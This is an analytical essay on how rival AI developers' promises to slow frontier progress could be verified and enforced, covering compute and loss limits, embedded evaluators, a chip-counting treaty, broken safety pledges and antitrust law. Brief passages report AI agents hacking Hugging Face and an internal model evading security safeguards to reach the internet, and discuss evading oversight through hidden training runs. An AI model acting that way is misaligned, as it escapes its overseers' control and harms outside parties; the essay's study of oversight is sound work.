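A company that cheats might also begin with a sudden jump in progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) worry that companies will keep discovering better training methods while a limit prevents them from using them. A company that broke the limit could then use all of them at once. If a cheating leader had stored up 4 months of progress, it would need only 3 more months at a pace of 2, instead of 7. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing down stores something up, such as idle chips or unreleased models. They would therefore restrict work on new training methods as well.

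A secret project would probably be slower than an open one, because it could use only some of the developer's chips and staff. Chip monitoring could help by exposing the project sooner and by keeping it small.

Measuring progress directly may be too imprecise to catch cheating. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't rule out an acceleration of either 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, their estimate also fell to 1.4 times when they included models from all developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that measurement is becoming more difficult. Inspectors would do better to check things they can count, such as chips and training runs.

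### What outsiders can check now

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it could expose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, training and broken commitments | Almost everything | In use at Anthropic; starting at OpenAI with less access |
| Published capability measures | Each company's pace | How efficiently it trains models | Voluntary |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false statements | Whatever the person knows | Some legal protection in California |
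| Satellite images | Large data centres | Very little | In use |
| A shared register of chips | Who has how much computing power | A company's size and plans | Proposed |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether chips are training models | Model designs and customers' data | Proposed |
| Monitors built into chips | The same, with fewer visits | Depends on the design | Proposed for treaty use |

Embedded evaluators are the most developed of these. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also uses SecureBio as an evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators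 but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

The level of access matters because many evaluations used to begin only when a model was finished. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before outsiders test it. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the attack did happen during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too little access or money, or if companies ignore what they find.

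Evaluators could reduce Coe and Vaynman's problem by inspecting developers thoroughly but disclosing little of what they find. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies could let METR check a common limit and tell each only whether the other had kept it. Each would still have to trust METR. Argentina and Brazil avoided relying on an outsider by each supplying inspectors to their joint agency, but a company would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers study its training methods.

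A company's own figures can help if evaluators check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The figures on computing power may be the hardest to fake. An evaluator who knows how many chips a company has can ask what all of them were doing, so a company hiding a training run would have to falsify records to show those chips doing something else.

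The company could still call the training run something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to prevent this by counting doubtful cases as work on capabilities. They would rather restrict some harmless research than let a company escape the limit by relabeling its work. They also ignore activities that use very little computing power, which is reasonable only as long as small experiments don't produce big advances.

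In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki suggested that developers promise not to go below a certain level of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's figures, which companies normally keep secret.

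Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. A loss limit would not prevent further training from turning today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which Larsen and colleagues think is plausible.

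A company could also cheat on the measure itself. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one without reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as a first step, because developers could correct its faults later.

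Whistleblowers may be the best protection against a company keeping secrets from its evaluators. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month. If 500 people know, there is a 92% chance that somebody will report it within a month. If only 20 know, the chance is less than 10% a month, and the secret has an even chance of lasting more than six months. Such secrets become easier to keep as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people need to know.

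Those odds also depend on what happens to people who talk. Tens of thousands worked for Biopreparat, but they lived in a police state, and it took about fifteen years for a senior scientist to defect. American AI researchers have far more freedom, though they may risk their careers and their shares. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some of them, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to manage serious risks, so an engineer who noticed a hidden training run might not qualify.

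SB 53 also requires companies to disclose how they manage risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as trusting the companies' expertise while giving the state power to check their claims. But the law can only reveal what it covers, and it did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

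### A treaty based on counting chips

A much stricter system appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

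- Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² arithmetic operations without asking permission.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

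To enforce this, governments would track new chips from the factory and use sales records, electricity data, intelligence services and surprise inspections to look for existing ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might do some of the monitoring.

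As a rough calculation, suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses half of that. Sixteen chips would then pass the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the legal maximum. A cheater would need about 250 chips to reach the maximum in three months. It could try to link sixteen hidden groups of 16 chips, but slow connections between the groups would slow the training.

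Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a model or running one for customers. Pretraining is fairly distinctive because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, since the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does for customers.

The treaty would also ban some research on training methods, because better methods could make models more capable without more computation. This may be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A ban on publishing is easy to check, but secret research is hard to detect because a few researchers with a small number of chips look much like any other software team.

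Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each carry out their own verification, so neither would have to trust a common agency. This makes cheating harder, but it brings the rival's inspectors closer to valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead. The inspections would also be far more intrusive than anything AI developers accept today.

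### Models that outsiders have never used

Rivals can't test a model that a company uses only internally. Kaplan's published charts include three such models at Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that the November model scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model from November.

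A limit that applied only when a company released a model would miss much of the race, because a developer could keep its best model secret and use it to build the next one. The limit would have to apply to training, and evaluators would need access from the beginning.

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed these models voluntarily, which is some evidence that each is willing to be more open if the other is. But rivals can't tell from a chart whether a company has left a model out, though an evaluator with full access to the company's training records could check.

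### What Kaplan's number means for compute limits

Kaplan also said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less computation than that.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so some of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below its threshold. The draft treaty's maximum is a hundred times lower, so a model just under SB 53's threshold would still far exceed it.

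The number matters more for how easily somebody could hide a training run. On the same assumptions as before, 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 25,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $800 million and use roughly 35 megawatts, as much as 30,000 homes. A government could afford that and might manage to disguise it, but it would be a large project with many suppliers. A project that needed ten times as many chips would be much easier to find.

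In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than some planners had assumed, so a pause can't safely last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered in 2026 would reduce this about threefold. On his figures, a secret project would still need around 10²⁶ operations to match it.

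Nesov's reply makes the immediate problem smaller, but hidden training would still get easier over time. If training became three times as efficient every year, as in his reply, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only 10²⁴ by early 2031. Somebody could then train it in three months with 250 of today's chips, which use about as much electricity as a large supermarket. Satellites and power records would be of little use in finding a project that small. The only way to avoid lowering a compute limit every year is to slow the discovery of better methods, the activity inspectors are least able to see.

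## Which promises AI developers have kept

AI developers have made public promises about safety since at least 2018, so a rival deciding whether to trust a new promise can check whether they kept earlier ones. Developers have kept some, but mostly those that were easy to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic each made a promise that could have forced it to stop racing, and each has since backed away from it.

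### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

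If a follower could be trusted to do this, the leader would have much less reason to race. OpenAI presented the clause as a real constraint. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI promised to stop competing with a project that had the right values, took enough care and was close enough to success. A breach would be hard to prove, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a project met those conditions. It could keep competing with every rival without ever conceding that one qualified.

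In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left the clause out. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside, and suggested that Altman's blog helped explain why. He had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. That argument is a reason not to help any single project win, even a careful one. OpenAI also had far more to lose by stepping aside in 2026 than when it made the promise as a small non-profit.

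### What companies promised the White House

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can do, study harms to society, and apply AI to major social problems. None of them promised to slow down. Neither Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer signed.

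*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Share of the 30 questions satisfied |
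|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Salesforce | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company got a zero if the researchers found no public proof, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The scoring was generous in other ways. For example, companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them.

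The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with its other figures.) Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. All 16 published what their models can do, but this also advertises the models, and Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage such reporting. Their study can't show how much the companies would have done without the pledge.

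Many of the promises were also too vague to break. The companies agreed "generally" to empower their safety teams, for example, without saying what that would involve. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises, and they faced no penalty for falling short.

### The promise to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The leading American developers published frameworks in time, although xAI's was only a draft. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them, so it could avoid having to stop by allowing more risk.

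Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained such a promise since September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

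Anthropic did act on the policy. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, for a new model that it thought might help people make biological weapons. But a company that writes its own rules can change them just before they apply, and eight days earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

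In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest explanation, which is that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

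Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become a mistake. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, except that the company announced its change of mind in advance. The notice was useful to rivals, who might otherwise have relied on a pause that was not going to happen.

People disagree about whether this broke a promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in that way "on more than a dozen occasions".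 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and that some now regard every lab's safety promises as worthless.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy replaces the promise to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of the new promises can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

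- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

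Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company would first have to announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did.

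Such a clause can be honest, since a company that would not pause while its rivals raced misleads everyone by promising to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think that admitting the constraint may be more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow, though they also worry that other developers will copy the weaker version. A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. If Anthropic's care depends on its rivals' care, they have a reason to be careful that they would not have if Anthropic were careful whatever they did.

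But a promise that depends on every competitor being careful can be undone by a single careless one. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors near the frontier and, for each one independently, a 90% chance of getting strong evidence that it is careful. The chance of getting that evidence for all four is 66%, and with eight competitors it drops to 43%. A careful competitor that keeps its methods secret has the same effect as a careless one, because the promise depends on Anthropic having evidence. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all race without breaking their promises.

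Anthropic's promise to pause while it has a significant lead has a different weakness, because pausing shrinks that lead. The promise would lapse whenever Anthropic decided that the remaining lead was no longer significant.

It is also unclear when either promise begins to apply. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is right at the policy's threshold for a doubling. However, the doubling must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research and likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and now says that steady progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

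### Conduct since September 2026

Anthropic has largely kept its promise to bring in outside evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, though EconoTimes notes that the company can still require redactions. Anthropic has also held early talks about having its models evaluated by Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

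OpenAI has kept its version only in part. The arrangements that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November are narrower than the employee-level access Altman had promised:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Access to records and versions of the model from that run |
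| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026 and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

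This is still an improvement on June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. Under the new terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

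Both companies have also delayed training. OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that pre-training had been due to start in November, and asks whether anyone else will follow.

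Reports differ on whether Anthropic is also holding back releases. Eadicicco (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026) says the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz describes only the delay in training. The two would affect rivals differently. If the company delays only a release, it can still use the model internally. A delay in pre-training slows the next model itself, although the company can keep improving existing ones through reinforcement learning.

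Anthropic's other new measure limits internal use directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Suppose a new model normally takes eight weeks to build and depends on the previous one's help throughout. A two-week wait would then lengthen each cycle to ten weeks and slow progress by 20%. If researchers can do most of the work with the older model while they wait, the effect will be much smaller.

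These delays are the first promises in this record that directly limit speed. They are short, and Anthropic chose their length and can end them at any time. In the essay announcing them, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

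### When a pledge needs a penalty

Voluntary pledges may work better if breaking them carries a penalty. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model in which pairs of developers race for a large prize. Developers that skip safety work move 1.5 times as fast as those that pay for it, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

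With the paper's main numbers and a 60% chance of disaster, a developer can expect these gains per round:

| | The other developer is careful | The other developer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced pledge changes none of these numbers, so a developer gains 10 by making one and breaking it. The gain would disappear if a penalty slowed a developer that broke its pledge from 1.5 to about 1.25 throughout the race.

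Two developers who trust each other can keep a pledge without penalties if the risk of disaster is above about 67%, because neither gains by being careless while the other is careful. Below about 34%, both earn more if both are careless. Between those two figures, penalties determine whether developers keep the pledge.

Han and colleagues compared penalties for breaking a pledge with penalties for all careless developers, and found that pledges did as well or better. They did not compare pledges with and without penalties. Developers who refuse to pledge face no penalty in their model, so they can move fast when the risk is low. When the risk is higher, the most successful pledgers are careful only with partners who have also pledged, so a developer that refuses gets a payoff of 31 instead of 51. These pledgers have a release clause much like Anthropic's, which helps in the model. But if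 punishing a developer for breaking its pledge slows the punisher just as much, some developers pledge and then cheat.

The release clause works so well partly because developers in the model race in pairs, so two careful developers can keep their agreement whatever a third one does. In the real race, a careless third developer could beat them both, and each would then have a reason to invoke its release clause. The paper leaves pledges among larger groups to future work. Its model also assumes that developers notice cheating. Because the model counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster, it treats carelessness as desirable at a 30% risk, which nobody would accept if the disaster could kill people outside the companies.

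Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the public reputation of a developer that cheats could serve as the penalty. Amodei describes something similar in recruitment, where other companies adopt a safety practice after losing candidates to Anthropic because of it. But the penalty would work only if the company lost enough researchers or customers to slow it down. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and METR's estimate from that autumn gives no sign that the criticism slowed the company.

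## What could bind companies under one government

Unlike warring states, American AI developers answer to courts. If they had a legal duty to slow down, a judge could fine a company that ignored it or order the company to stop training. In early December 2026 they had no such duty. Congress had set no limit, and antitrust law made it risky for the companies to agree on one themselves.

### The White House accord

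On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI build AI models, and the sixth signatory, Nvidia, is best known for the chips that run them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that frontier developers should have:

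- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

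None of the four layers limits speed, so a company could have all of them and still train its next model as fast as possible. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

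The pressure to race could return in the fourth layer. Directors normally answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the company slows down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also consider its public mission, but outsiders generally can't sue them for neglecting it.

Existing law gives the accord a little force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and in 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The agency might pursue a developer that falsely advertised independent audits. But the offence would be misleading customers, so the law wouldn't stop a company from racing if it was honest about doing so.

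### When a promise to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without asking about the reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

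An agreement to slow innovation can also break antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting the charge and promised not to make such agreements. Claiming that an agreement protects safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society said that competing on price would lead to dangerous engineering, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

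Four AI users from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 of the Sherman Act on 18 September 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Their complaint uses no leaked emails or secret witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

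In the complaint, the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's call for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The public endorsements look like weak evidence of a deal. "Dario is right" contains no terms, and Hassabis said the details still needed working through. It may matter more that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs would still have to show that this work produced an agreement to slow down, and that the agreement harmed them. Huamani reports that the alleged harm is to paying subscribers, who might get worse products than they would without a slowdown.

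The latest reports on the case, including Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, are from September and cover only the filing. A judge would normally decide first whether the facts in the complaint, if true, could amount to an agreement.

Whatever the outcome, the law encourages the companies to make promises that rivals can't rely on. A believable agreement would have precise limits, inspections and penalties, which a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy. The companies' safest defence is that they promised each other nothing. Each may lawfully slow down in response to a rival's slowdown, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Even keeping a promise carries some risk. Anthropic's delay of its next training run in November gave rivals a reason to trust it, but the plaintiffs could also cite the delay in their case.

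The president's approval doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In the 1930s, major American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to raise prices, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Under that ruling, the signatories of the White House accord may meet to discuss standards, but they can't rely on the accord as a defence if they agree to limit the pace of AI development.

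### The dispute over an exemption

Congress could exempt AI developers from antitrust law, but the proposed exemptions differ in scope. Amodei's narrow waiver would cover certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would protect a coordinated slowdown. Only the broader exemption would let them sign a court-enforceable contract to slow down.

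Earlier in the year, before the September proposals, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption had not become law by 2 December.

In 2015 Congress wrote a narrow exemption that let competitors share information about cyber threats, but not about their future competitive plans. A similar exemption for AI would help developers warn each other about a dangerous model. It would not help them agree on a pace, because that would require them to discuss when each planned to train its next model.

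The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted their sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he objected to companies asking for more safety regulation while also asking for permission to agree on limits themselves. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that wants a law may want a private agreement until Congress passes one. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown could save each company billions in training costs while its customers wait longer for better models.

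Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several who thought courts could already tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. The most common view was that the companies needed guidance rather than a new law. The Justice Department can give this guidance in a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. Another warned that if regulators start weighing lost competition against safety, they will face demands to weigh many other social goals too.

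Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for shared tests, incident reports and common evaluators, but it offers less protection for a slowdown. A business review letter describes only what the Justice Department intends to do, so consumers like the plaintiffs in *Buist* could still sue. Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse but still want safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership.

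Sacks thinks regulation would have the same effect as a cartel. He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and all the revenue of one that takes in $50 million. Sacks also said the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

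Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, mention their concern that models anyone can download and change may end up with few safeguards. That answers the claim that small models don't need rules, but not the complaint about cost. Congress could address that complaint by applying the strictest rules only to companies that spend, for example, more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exempt most start-ups. The threshold would still have to be low enough to cover a serious follower.

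### How cartels keep their promises

Cartels are the best evidence on whether competitors can police an agreement without a court's help. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many break up within a year and others last for decades. Many economists had expected cartels to collapse quickly, because members of an illegal cartel can't sue one another and each can gain by secretly selling more than its share.

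Cheating was also a smaller problem than expected in theory. It destroyed some cartels, but the biggest threats were new competitors and members' failure to renegotiate when conditions changed. Successful cartels built organisations that could adjust the terms and monitor the members. Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between the number of companies in an industry and how well they collude, so the small number of frontier developers is less reassuring than it seems.

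*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a study of 81 international cartels, found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when sales shifted, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. The punishment may not have caused the breakups, since a cartel in trouble has more cheats to punish. But the findings suggest that developers should agree in advance on how to compensate a company that falls behind, instead of relying on the threat to resume racing.

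In the lysine cartel of the 1990s, five makers of the animal-feed additive reported their monthly sales to one another, and a company that sold more than its quota was supposed to buy from those that had sold less. The cartel ended after an executive at one of the companies secretly recorded meetings for the FBI.

The Phoebus cartel is closer to AI pacing, because its members agreed to hold back the quality of their products. From 1924 the world's leading light-bulb makers limited the life of a standard household bulb to 1,000 hours, although many had previously lasted longer. Factories sent samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. The limit worked for years, but cheap bulbs from companies outside the cartel weakened it in the 1930s, and the Second World War ended it. The cartel shows that competitors can verify and enforce a limit on progress,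 but also why regulators distrust such limits, since customers got worse bulbs.

Frontier AI has few leading companies, and they publish test results for many of their products. Both features help cartels, but the features that hurt cartels seem stronger. Former employees start new companies, foreign developers wouldn't be bound by an American agreement, and the technology changes so fast that members would have to renegotiate their limits constantly. Limits on AI progress would also be harder to check than limits on how long a light bulb burns, because developers don't yet agree on how to measure progress.

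A cartel's members also need to expect a long future together. Suppose n companies share a market equally. If one cheats, it takes the whole market for a year, and after that competition wipes out everyone's profits. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value of next year's profits compared with this year's. Five companies need a δ of at least 0.8, so a δ of 0.9 is enough. But suppose there is also a chance each year that somebody builds a system that ends the contest for good. If that chance is more than about 11%, the future is worth too little and the agreement fails. It also fails if the others take three years to notice the cheating.

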